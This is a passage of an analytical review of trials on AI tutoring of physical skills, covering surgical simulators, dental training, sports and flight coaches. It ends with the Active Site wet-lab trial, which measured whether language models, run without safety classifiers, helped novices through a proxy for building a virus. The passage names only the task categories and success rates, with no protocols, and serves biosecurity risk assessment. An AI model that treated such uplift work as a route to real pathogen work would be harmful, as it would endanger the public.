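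Students may have done better on the fifth attempt because a voice was still correcting them, as the guidance hypothesis would predict. But the final operation was also longer and harder, so the skill may not have transferred to it. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, ran a trial in 2024, published the following year, that partly fixed this by adding a sixth practice attempt without any feedback. They analysed 87 students in three groups. All three received feedback only when ICEMS detected an error, but it came from different sources:

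- ICEMS itself (30 students)
- a resident who read out ICEMS's exact words (29 students)
- a resident who saw the same alert but phrased the advice to suit the student (28 students)

The group with tailored advice scored 0.26 higher than the ICEMS group on both the fourth and fifth attempts. On the sixth attempt, which had no feedback, overall scores did not differ significantly between any of the groups, although the tailored group still had lower bleeding and injury risk than the ICEMS group. On the realistic operation, the tailored group again scored higher than the ICEMS group, by 0.20. Giglio and colleagues suggest that tiredness may explain the sixth attempt. That is possible, but students were presumably more tired during the realistic operation, which came later.

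| Comparison (lead in ICEMS score) | Fifth practice attempt | Realistic operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022: VOA over remote instructor | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 2022: VOA over no feedback | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 2024: ICEMS over instructor in the room | 0.33 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 2024: ICEMS over scores only | 0.27 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| 2025: tailored human advice over ICEMS | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Students taught by VOA kept their advantage over their comparison group better than students taught by ICEMS did. VOA gave its feedback between attempts, so its students always operated unaided and had to remember what they had learned. This result is consistent with students coming to depend on correction given during an attempt, but the evidence is weak because the two tutors were tested in separate trials with different comparison groups.

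The 2025 trial gives good reason to keep human teachers, but a single resident gave all the tailored advice. If he was an unusually good teacher, another might not have the same effect. The trial shows what a human teacher can add to ICEMS, but it had no group taught by a human without AI data, so it can't show whether ICEMS improves human teaching.

In a randomized crossover trial published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, Giglio and colleagues tested expert teaching and AI feedback in succession. They report that students who had first learned from an expert improved significantly with feedback from ICEMS. They suggest that training should begin with an expert who explains the aims of the operation, and that later sessions should use the AI's error data.

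The usual worry in misuse is someone who has no expert to ask, so the relevant comparison is between an AI tutor and no tutor. Two of the trials come close to it. On the realistic operation, human raters gave the VOA group 4.63 on a seven-point scale and the no-feedback group 3.86, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the 2024 trial, they gave the ICEMS group 4.30 and the scores-only group 3.47, a significant difference. The AI-tutored group therefore scored about 0.8 of a point higher in both trials, even though ICEMS's own scores showed a large benefit in one and no clear benefit in the other. The raters agreed poorly in 2024, but this is less of a problem here than it seems, because random disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect and doesn't tend to create a false one.

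### Repeated errors and unplanned side effects

Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues followed up the 2025 trial in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, counting how often each group needed correcting. Over four attempts, the ICEMS group received 1,464 instructions, the group that heard the same words from a resident received 1,183, and the group given tailored advice received 728. That is about 49 per student with ICEMS and 26 with tailored advice.

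Students with ICEMS needed about 12.8 instructions on their first attempt with feedback and 12.6 on their last, so they were still making about as many detectable errors after dozens of corrections. In the tailored group, the number of instructions fell from 8.5 to 4.6.

The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. One of ICEMS's six instructions is "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance", which states a goal but not how a beginner can reach it. A resident watching the screen can say which vessel to seal or how to hold the forceps. Hearing the script from a person made less difference, since the second group did not consistently need fewer instructions than the ICEMS group.

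The count could understate errors, because a resident giving a longer explanation might miss the next alert. But the tailored group also did better on the simulator's own measurements. By the fifth attempt, its students held their instrument tips 6.6 millimetres apart on average, compared with 9.9 in the ICEMS group. Most of that difference remained on the sixth attempt, after the feedback had stopped.

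Although the study addressed feedback frequency, its results do not test the guidance hypothesis because it did not assign students to hear more or less feedback. Students who made more errors heard more of it.

An automated tutor can also change aspects of performance that it doesn't measure. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) compared recordings of the VOA and no-feedback groups from the 2022 trial with those of 14 neurosurgeons. VOA's designers had chosen its four targets from a pool of 270 measurements. The researchers analysed 180 of these and found 52 that VOA had not taught but that had changed significantly in the VOA group and not in the no-feedback group.

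By the end, students taught by VOA did less damage to healthy tissue, and on that measure they reached the neurosurgeons' level. But they moved the dominant hand about 6.5 millimetres per second more slowly than students who had received no feedback, a large gap given that the neurosurgeons averaged 13.5. They also removed the tumour more slowly, by about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate. The students without feedback had sped up with practice, while the VOA group had not.

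VOA told students to keep their instruments together and control the acceleration of the non-dominant hand. Moving slowly is an easy way to do both, and VOA never penalised slowness. This is a plausible explanation, though the study did not test it. The figure of 52 also needs some caution because the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. With 180 tests, about nine changes would look significant by chance even if nothing had happened. Many of the measurements also overlap, so the 52 changes are not all separate effects.

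Blinded human raters had nevertheless given the VOA group higher marks for economy of movement than the group without feedback. Either surgeons see slow, steady work as economical, or the loss of speed mattered less than the individual measurements suggest.

### A suturing trial with a camera

The McGill tutors depend on a simulator that tracks the exact position of each instrument. *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial at Johns Hopkins University that used a camera and a pad of artificial skin, which is closer to how people practise most manual skills. Twelve medical students with some suturing experience each closed a cut with four stitches. They did this four times, with feedback after the second attempt and a reminder before the last.

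Software located the student's hands in the video, divided the work into gestures such as passing the needle or tying a knot, and measured each hand's rotation and the distance between its thumb and index finger. It then compared these measurements with the averages of five experts. Students in the AI group were told their three largest deviations, such as turning the right hand further than an expert would while tying a knot, and watched short expert clips of those gestures. The other students watched an expert place a complete stitch.

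On average, the AI group moved closer to the experts' hand positions and the other group moved further away, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.254). A significant result was unlikely with only six students per group. The figures in the paper imply a difference of about 1.0, which is as large as the expert value itself, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.9 to 2.9. The data are therefore compatible with both a huge benefit and substantial harm. Confidence rose similarly in both groups.

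Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the trial measured whether students held their hands like experts, not whether they sewed better. Gomez and colleagues say that four attempts may be too few and that beginners may struggle to turn such feedback into better practice. Publicity for the project was more enthusiastic. According to Medical Design & Development's *New AI Could Teach the Next Generation of Surgeons*, initial trials suggested that AI could be "a powerful substitute teacher" for more experienced students.

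### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Two reviews pooled the few available trials and reached different conclusions about skill and mental effort. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) found that learners with AI tutoring scored 0.20 points higher on OSATS than those with expert instruction (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference.

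The two teams disagree on OSATS because they included different studies. Both used the 2022 McGill trial, in which the AI group scored 0.23 higher. Hanna and colleagues added the 2024 trial, in which the AI group scored 0.19 higher, and a 2019 study from Taiwan by Yang and Shulruf. The Taiwanese study carried 79.9% of the weight, even though Hanna and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias. It also tested a course that combined expert teaching with AI assessment, so it is weak evidence on AI as an alternative to an expert. Shah and colleagues left out both the 2024 trial and the Taiwanese study and instead included a 2025 trial of a tutor called MetaGP-SurGED, in which the students with human teachers scored 0.30 higher.

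An advantage of 0.20 that depends on such choices deserves little weight. Hanna and colleagues found that the advantage lost statistical significance when they removed any one of their three studies, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

The two teams reported partly different results on mental effort. Researchers distinguish three kinds of cognitive load, which students rate on questionnaires. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, extraneous load from effort that doesn't help learning, such as decoding a confusing instruction, and germane load from the learning itself. Hanna and colleagues found that extraneous load was 0.23 points higher with AI. Shah and colleagues found that AI lowered total load by 0.17 points and intrinsic load by 0.27 points, but made no significant difference to extraneous load.

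The clearest conflict is over extraneous load, largely because of the 2024 trial. Students in that trial who heard ICEMS's instructions while operating reported more extraneous load than those with a resident beside them. Without this trial, the estimate by Hanna and colleagues falls to 0.13 and is no longer significant. Shah and colleagues excluded the trial, possibly because they accepted only students without surgical experience and four of its students had completed a surgical rotation. If so, they applied the rule unevenly, because they included the 2025 trial, in which 33 of the 87 students had done a rotation or clerkship or had shadowed a surgeon.

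That 2025 trial also poses a problem for both meta-analyses because it had no group taught by experts without AI. Both teams instead counted the residents who read out ICEMS's sentences as the expert instruction. That part of the pooled data compares the same words in two different voices, so it cannot show how an AI tutor compares with a surgeon who decides what to say.

The two teams agree that overall ICEMS scores show no significant difference between AI and human teaching, but the trials varied so much that the average means little. The 2022 trial reported a very large advantage for AI, and when Hanna and colleagues excluded it, the estimated difference was zero.

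### Training on more than one day

The three McGill trials gave students many attempts, but all within one visit and with no follow-up. In the trial by Fazlollahi and colleagues, students performed the realistic operation minutes after their last practice attempt, too soon for forgetting or a night's sleep to affect the result. The operation therefore tested transfer rather than retention, although the paper describes it as a measure of "learning and skill retention". Shah and colleagues also conclude that the evidence does not establish whether the skills last.

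In a trial that Wu and colleagues published in 2024, surgeons practised over several operations on real patients. According to Hanna and colleagues, the study ran from May 2022 to August 2023, and 18 surgeons in China each removed five gallbladders under supervision. AI software analysed the videos and produced a report on each operation. One group then had a 30-minute coaching session based on the report, while the other reviewed its own work. The coached surgeons improved more in performance and safety.

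This design is closer to how people learn a difficult skill, with a long gap between attempts and a diagnosis before the next one. But the coached group received half an hour of coaching as well as the AI's analysis, and the coaching might have helped just as much on its own. Separating the two effects would require a third group whose coaches had watched the operation but not seen the analysis.

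Surgical training can support longer studies. The same review describes a 16-session simulation course in Chile that had no AI tutor, after which first-year residents outperformed general surgeons in an advanced operation. Researchers could find out whether a lead from the first day lasts by randomly giving half the trainees on such a course an automated tutor and testing everyone again a month after the course ends.

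## Studies of language-model coaches for physical skills

The surgical tutors measured a student's movements precisely but couldn't answer questions. A language-model coach uses a large language model to write or speak feedback, and can sometimes discuss a correction with the learner. Its main difficulty is determining what happened during an attempt. Some coaches receive only what the learner types, while others receive camera images, body positions or instrument readings. Other software may do much of the diagnosis before the language model gives feedback.

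Researchers have tried language-model coaches on harmless skills such as dentistry, basketball and simulated flying. In most of the studies, developers ran a small test of their own new system. Two of the three largest trials used ordinary ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT in dental training

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education*, randomly assigned 187 senior dental students at a Chinese university to learn a procedure for a week, either from videos alone or from videos plus ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group used the free GPT-3.5 version, which handled only text and so could not see a student's work. Students chose when to ask it for help, for example when they were unsure of a step or wanted to check the procedure. This design is close to the attempt-and-advice loop.

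At the end of the week, every student took a 15-minute test on a virtual-reality simulator, which scored them automatically. The ChatGPT group averaged 73.1 points and the video group 65.5. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a model that was already old at the time, and its 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 11 points.

Nearly all of the benefit went to students with weak spatial ability, which a mental rotation test had measured before training. Among students below the median on that test, those with ChatGPT scored 70.2 and those without it scored 55.4. Above the median, the scores were 76.6 and 73.9, which did not differ significantly. The two effects differ by about 12 points, more than three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the same is true of other skills, a trial that recruits able participants could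 miss most of the uplift.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this trial. The published results don't show how often students used ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues say its answers were difficult to check because every student asked something different. They also don't report whether students in the video group used a chatbot on their own, which would have hidden some of the benefit. One secondary result is hard to believe. The researchers used pupil dilation as a sign of mental effort, and the two groups' averages were about five standard deviations apart, which would mean that almost every student in the video group strained more than almost every student with ChatGPT.

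A second trial, by an overlapping team at the same university, compared ChatGPT with a teacher. In *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, Wen, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 123 students practise for an hour a day over seven days on a simulator whose handles pushed back as a real instrument would. One group could ask ChatGPT unlimited questions through a browser on a separate computer, using prompt templates that the researchers supplied, while the other could ask an instructor in the room, also without limit. Research assistants monitored ChatGPT's output for errors, so the students may have received better advice than ChatGPT alone would have given.

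Two experts marked a 30-minute practical test without knowing which group each student was in. The ChatGPT group averaged 77.3 out of 100 and the teacher's group 67.4, a difference of 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 14.9). It would be surprising if a chatbot really taught a manual skill that much better than a professional who could watch the student's hands. The instructors seem to have mainly answered questions, which is a limited use of a teacher, and students may have felt freer to ask a chatbot. Wen and colleagues did not record how students used ChatGPT, so they could not check this.

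Another possible explanation is that the ChatGPT group started with better spatial ability. After training, it was also 13 to 16 points ahead on three general tests of spatial ability, such as mentally rotating shapes on cards. A week of asking a chatbot questions is unlikely to have caused that. The researchers had balanced the groups on theoretical knowledge but did not measure spatial ability beforehand. Scores on the card test and the dental test had a correlation of 0.59, so better spatial ability at the start could account for roughly six of the ten points on the dental test. However, random assignment would produce a spatial ability gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. Perhaps the ChatGPT group, which reported more enjoyment and engagement, tried harder on every test.

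The paper's figures are also not quite consistent. Wen and colleagues divided the teacher's group into three clusters, with average scores from 59 to 72 and standard deviations of about 10. Combining those clusters cannot produce the standard deviation of 16 reported for the whole group. A smaller standard deviation would make the main result more significant, so the inconsistency doesn't account for that result, but it is a reason for an independent replication.

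Both trials tested manual skill only once, at the end, so there is no learning curve for the seven days of practice. The data can't show whether students with ChatGPT needed fewer attempts, improved sooner or would eventually have reached a higher level of skill. Neither trial tested retention weeks later. Wen and colleagues list performance after the AI is withdrawn as a question for future research.

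Apart from laboratory trials with novices, these two trials appear to be the only sizeable ones in which people spent several days learning a physical skill with a chatbot. Only the trial by Wen and colleagues dates from 2026.

### Two surgical studies

The meta-analysis by Shah and colleagues includes a trial of the MetaGP-SurGED tutor, published in 2025. Sun and colleagues divided 124 third-year medical students into three groups: 41 used the AI tutor, 41 had a human tutor and 42 studied alone. The human-tutored group scored slightly higher than the AI group on the OSATS scale, but the difference was not significant. The review does not give the score of the students who studied alone, although comparing them with the AI group would be more useful for judging what the tutor offers someone who has no teacher.

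It is also unclear whether MetaGP-SurGED can hold a conversation. Shah and colleagues group it with systems that give automatic, real-time feedback on measures such as accuracy and economy of movement, a description that would fit a sensor-based tutor such as ICEMS at least as well as a chatbot. Until this is clear, the trial is better treated as evidence about automated tutors in general.

*Using a Large Language Model (LLM) to provide effective human-like coaching* (Sen, 2024), a smaller study done as a student project at Carleton University, did use a language model to comment on suturing. Its 20 participants each made several attempts. Those who received the model's feedback did not improve significantly more than those who didn't, although Sen reports a larger effect size with consistent feedback. With ten people per group, only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more would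 be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

### Coaches that observe an attempt

A coach with a camera can detect mistakes that the learner missed, and it doesn't rely on the learner remembering to send a picture. Many of the novices in the eight-week laboratory trial never sent one.

Lee, Saiki and colleagues (2026), in *ViSTAR*, describe a basketball coach that uses an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the player's view of the room. An expert's movement appears as a three-dimensional figure that the player can walk around and copy. The player then records an attempt, and the system produces its comment in several steps:

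1. Software estimates the player's joint positions from a single ordinary camera.
2. It stretches or compresses the timing of the recording to match the expert's, so that a slow player isn't marked wrong merely for being slow.
3. A classifier picks out the joint differences that matter most.
4. GPT-4 receives these as short written instructions, such as moving the left knee to the left, and turns them into one or two sentences of advice.

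The language model therefore has no direct view of the player. It mostly rephrases a diagnosis made by other software, and either stage can introduce mistakes. Lee and colleagues had no recordings of beginners paired with experts, so they trained the classifier on expert movements with random errors added. The classifier found 95% of the altered joints, and 83% of the joints it flagged had been altered. But real beginners' errors aren't random, since a player who looks down at the ball will change the position of his head, back and arms together.

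The prompt given to GPT-4 may also encourage it to guess. The prompt's worked example gives measurements for only the left knee and left elbow, but its sample answer warns about losing balance and suggests adjusting the right leg. A good coach might infer this, but the measurements don't support it.

Lee and colleagues ran two user studies (16 participants) that relied on preferences and self-reports. In one, players generally preferred the AI's comments to a human coach's, particularly for identifying posture errors and giving concrete corrections. In the other, players compared ViSTAR with watching recordings of themselves and said ViSTAR helped them notice problems with posture and balance. Lee and colleagues say the small sample limits what they can claim about performance.

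The best evidence that a camera-based coach changes performance comes from *CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for teaching blind people to walk through a doorway with a robot guide dog. A camera on the learner's chest takes a picture every half second. GPT-5.1 turns each picture into a structured description, noting for example that the door is closed and the person is standing too far away. It then assembles the descriptions into a timeline, infers why the attempt went badly and suggests a correction, such as standing about an arm's length from the door before reaching for the handle. The learner can also explain aloud what happened, which may help when the picture is ambiguous.

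Yu and colleagues tested CANINE on 20 sighted people wearing blindfolds. Ten were coached by CANINE and ten received general spoken instructions. Each person attended one session of about 40 minutes, including 11 minutes of training. Afterwards, the coached group took an average of 11.1 seconds to open the door, compared with 14.5 for the other group, and 11.4 seconds to enter the room, compared with 14.4. Both differences were statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in walking up to the door, probably because the person only had to follow the robot.

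The coached group got different practice as well as better advice. CANINE split the task into three parts and had people practise whichever part they were worst at, for up to six short rounds, while the comparison group walked through the whole task three times. CANINE also adjusted the robot's behaviour, for instance by having it stop closer to the door. Participants rated practising the parts separately as the most helpful feature, ahead of the personalised feedback. The trial therefore supports the combination of these features, but the language model's diagnosis might have contributed little. Testing that would have required a comparison group that practised the same parts with only general instructions.

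CANINE is also the only one of these systems whose developers are known to have retested learners weeks later. Five of the ten coached participants returned after two weeks. They had become faster at opening the door and slightly slower at the other two parts. Yu and colleagues suggest that the skill continued to consolidate during the break. With only five people, the changes could also be due to chance, and those who returned may not have been typical. Nobody from the comparison group returned, so it is unknown whether the coached group's lead lasted.

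Only one blind person, a 70-year-old man, took part in a coaching session. His time for opening the door fell from 22.4 seconds to 9.1. Some of that improvement would have come from practice alone, since the blindfolded comparison group got about 4.5 seconds faster.

### Feedback between attempts and during movement

Both ViSTAR and CANINE give spoken or written advice after an attempt, partly because they are too slow to give it during one. ViSTAR takes about three seconds to process a recording and write a comment, and a dribble is over by then. CANINE takes about 21 seconds, and two alternatives that gave the model the whole video took more than 40. Yu and colleagues also wanted to avoid distracting someone walking through a door without being able to see.

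*Hand by Hand* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes FlightAxis, a system designed to help trainees during the movement itself. It gives GPT-4o the flight simulator's readings, such as altitude, pitch and speed, along with relevant passages from flight manuals. When the aircraft drifts off course, the system sends electrical pulses to the trainee's forearm that make the muscles contract and nudge the control stick in the right direction. The trainee can resist the nudge. A voice also names the instrument to check.

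One argument for electrical pulses is that words are often too vague to guide a continuous movement. An instruction to push the stick forward doesn't specify how far or how fast, while a push on the arm can convey both. Not every skill has this problem. A potter can follow advice to use less water without knowing exactly how hard she is pressing, but if she is told to press more gently, she may not know how much to ease off.

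Errors are harder to catch during a movement than in written advice, which a learner can stop to question. In tests on four flying tasks, the model's output met the researchers' standard an average of 93.2% of the time. At one judgement per second, that rate would give about four faulty judgements a minute, though some would be harmless and not every judgement leads to a pulse.

Xiang and colleagues report that trainees who had FlightAxis completed tasks significantly faster than those who trained alone. The trainees did not feel that it made the work easier, but said it made them more aware of flaws in their flying. Completion time is an indirect measure of flying skill, because a pilot mainly has to hold the right height, speed and direction. And if the system is moving the stick, it is partly responsible for the faster flight. Only a flight without the electrodes would show what the trainee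 had learned. Xiang and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that overly directive physical guidance can make learners dependent on it, which is also the concern of the guidance hypothesis.

| Coach | What the model receives | When feedback arrives | Comparison | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, 2025 dental trial | Typed questions | When the student asks | Videos alone | Test score 7.6 points higher |
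| ChatGPT, 2026 dental trial | Typed questions | When the student asks | Teacher answering questions | Test score 9.9 points higher |
| ViSTAR | Text summary of joint differences | Comments after an attempt, visual cues during practice | Human coach's comments; self-observation | Players preferred it |
| CANINE | Chest-camera images, optional speech | After an attempt | General instructions | About 3 seconds faster on two of three parts |
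| FlightAxis | Flight simulator readings | During the movement | Training alone | Shorter completion times |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive the same advice at different times, so they can't show which timing is better. The right timing probably depends on the task. Feedback after the attempt had worked well for walking through a door. But when Yu and colleagues adapted CANINE to teach the blind participant to take an object from a robot arm, he needed feedback while his hand was moving, because feedback after the attempt came too late to be useful.

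When each attempt takes hours or days, a 20-second delay hardly matters, and a chatbot can respond between steps as well as between attempts. If a step depends on a quick or delicate movement, however, a chatbot without suitable sensors can explain the step beforehand and comment on the result, but it can't correct the hand as it moves.

### Scoring advice without a learner

Training people is slow and expensive, so some researchers score the advice itself. *AIDE* (Ito, 2026) describes a system that writes coaching comments from a learner's body position alone. While being trained, the system compares learners with experts doing the same movement. Once trained, it needs only the learner's recording, which is more practical because a beginner practising alone rarely has a matching recording of an expert.

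The test data came from videos of basketball and football players, with spoken comments from expert coaches. A language model had condensed the coach's comment on each video into a one-sentence summary and lists of body parts that were moving well or badly, and people had checked the results for the test set. Ito compared AIDE's output with these summaries on 190 basketball videos and 62 football videos. On basketball, AIDE scored higher on most measures than simpler systems that also worked without an expert recording, and did about as well as systems that required one. When two language models were used to choose between pairs of comments, their choices were broadly consistent with these results.

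No learner heard the advice, so these scores can't show whether it would improve anyone's play. They may not even show whether the advice was right. If a coach says "bend your knees more before you release the ball", the answer "bend your elbows more before you release the ball" shares almost every word but gives different advice, while "sink lower before the shot" shares few words and means much the same. A language model acting as judge can recognise the paraphrase, but it may also give higher scores to advice that merely sounds like a coach. The coach's comment is also only one opinion about what the player should fix first.

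AIDE also represents the player as only 17 points on the body and leaves out the ball, so the model can't tell whether a shot went in and might criticise an unusual movement that works. Scoring the text of a system's feedback is useful for rejecting systems that produce irrelevant comments, and it costs far less than a trial. But using those scores to predict uplift would require evidence that systems with better scores also produce better players, and Ito's experiments weren't designed to provide it.

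Yu and colleagues ran a similar check on CANINE before testing it on people. Eight judges compared its comments on ten videos with those of two simpler designs. They preferred CANINE's comments in 51% of their choices and those of the simpler designs in 33% and 16%, but rated CANINE's factual accuracy at only 3.6 out of 5. People coached by CANINE still improved more than the comparison group, so a training programme that includes such a coach may be useful even if the coach's comments are not very accurate, at least when attempts are short and a mistaken correction does little harm.

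### Preference ratings and measured skill

Preference ratings reflect the learner's response more directly than text scores do, but a comment can seem clear and specific without helping. A player who hears that his left elbow is too high may value the precision, even if the elbow has little to do with his missed shots. Similarly, the postal workers liked their least effective practice schedule best.

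User ratings in these studies were mixed. ViSTAR's users preferred its comments to a coach's, but there is no good measure of whether they played better. In the 2026 dental trial, the ChatGPT group reported more enjoyment and scored higher. CANINE's users rated it more useful than the comparison group rated general instructions, but the two groups rated workload and overall usability similarly. Seven of the ten people coached by CANINE preferred a human expert who coached them afterwards. They liked that the expert could adjust their posture by hand and answer questions while they moved. Two preferred the robot, partly for its consistency and privacy.

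That preference doesn't show that the human coach taught better. Everyone practised with CANINE before working with the human coach, so even a comparison of their times would have mixed the coach's contribution with the benefit of extra practice.

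## Laboratory trials that ran over many sessions

In most of the studies of language-model coaches, people practised for a single session or, at most, a week. Hong and colleagues gave novices eight weeks in a biology laboratory, with no limit on failed attempts. Their trial for the nonprofit Active Site is the largest published test of whether chatbots help people learn hands-on laboratory work. They also recorded how many attempts participants needed and when participants succeeded, so the trial offers some evidence about the learning curve as well as the final success rate.

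### Design of the Active Site trial

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Most of its 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial held 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, and the average participant attended 37.

Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. Participants were then randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use only the internet, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group could ask other people for help online.

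Participants worked alone on five tasks:

- pipetting, which means measuring out very small volumes of liquid
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA
- virus production, with a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself
- RNA measurement

The middle three form the "core sequence", a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they had time for.

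The proxy is incomplete because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, some tasks were simpler than the real ones, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that success on the separate tasks doesn't show that a novice could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project without more expertise.

Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people scoring their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code, and two coordinators mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. The researchers lowered the standard for virus production after the trial had ended but before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour one side.

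### Success rates

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
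| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row was the primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. Its interval is wide enough that the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

The primary outcome also depended heavily on a few unusually capable people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. If success at cloning and success at virus production had otherwise been unrelated, about two people in each group would have completed the core sequence. Five people in one group and four in the other completed it, so people who succeeded at one hard task tended to succeed at the other. Because there were so few such people, random assignment could easily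 have put one or two more of them in the control arm and hidden a real benefit.

Cell culture had the strongest individual result, but it fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). That figure comes from a one-sided test, which checked only whether the models helped, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 80% with models and 63% without, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). Analyzing only people who kept attending can introduce bias, because the models might affect who stays. There is little sign of that here, since 64 people in each group met the attendance rule. Still, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple comparisons, so one result near the threshold is only modest evidence.

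They also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about the likely effect and updates them with the results. Its main advantage is that it uses 279 task successes instead of nine. The model assumes each person has a general level of skill and uses the estimated effect on each task to refine the estimates for the others. For a new task similar to these five, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the AI models help at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

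This estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and five tasks are a small basis for predicting a sixth. The estimate also assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, but a dangerous project might consist mostly of steps like cloning, where the models didn't raise the success rate.

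### Expected and actual results

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people per group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate they actually saw in the control arm, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need roughly 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same kind of test.

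Their assumptions for the separate tasks show where the plan went wrong:

| Task | Assumed, without and with models | Observed, without and with models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell culture | 53% and 58% | 55% and 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18% and 16% |
| Virus production | 42% and 63% | 12% and 18% |

Hong and colleagues expected models to help most with cloning, which involves a lot of planning on a computer, and hardly at all with cell culture, which depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The observed differences were the other way round. If that pattern is real, it does not fit well with the simple view that chatbots can help with written knowledge but not with tacit knowledge. They also write that cell culture was much easier for the control arm than they expected, although the control arm's 55% is very close to the 53% in their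 plan.

Outside forecasters also expected more from the models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to predict the primary outcome before the results were known.

| Group | Median forecast without models | Median forecast with models | Ratio of the two |
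| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The overall forecast of 12% for the control arm wasn't clearly wrong, since five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The forecast of 27% for the model arm was much too high, since the data for that arm are compatible with a true rate of only about 2% to 13%.

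Parry and colleagues conclude that virologists made the worst forecasts, which is true in absolute terms. But the virologists' mistake was mostly to overestimate novices in general. Their forecasts imply the smallest relative benefit from the models, very close to the 1.32 that the Bayesian analysis later estimated for the core sequence. I wouldn't read much into this, because there were only 17 virologists and the result is so imprecise.

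The result changed forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Progress through the steps

A person who gets through six of seven steps counts as a failure in the table of success rates, just like someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided each task after pipetting into steps, such as starting, requesting materials, requesting the correct materials and producing something that met a first standard. A larger share of the model arm reached 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it divided the tasks differently.)

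The 21 leads are closer to four pieces of evidence, one for each task, because the steps within a task aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so if a few more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to lead at every later step too. The four tasks aren't fully independent either, since some people contributed to all of them.

The researchers dealt with this by recording only the furthest step each person reached. They then estimated an odds ratio for each of the four tasks, with a ratio above 1 meaning that people with models tended to get further. The probability that the ratio was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96%. No single result is conclusive, but all four suggest that people with models tended to get further.

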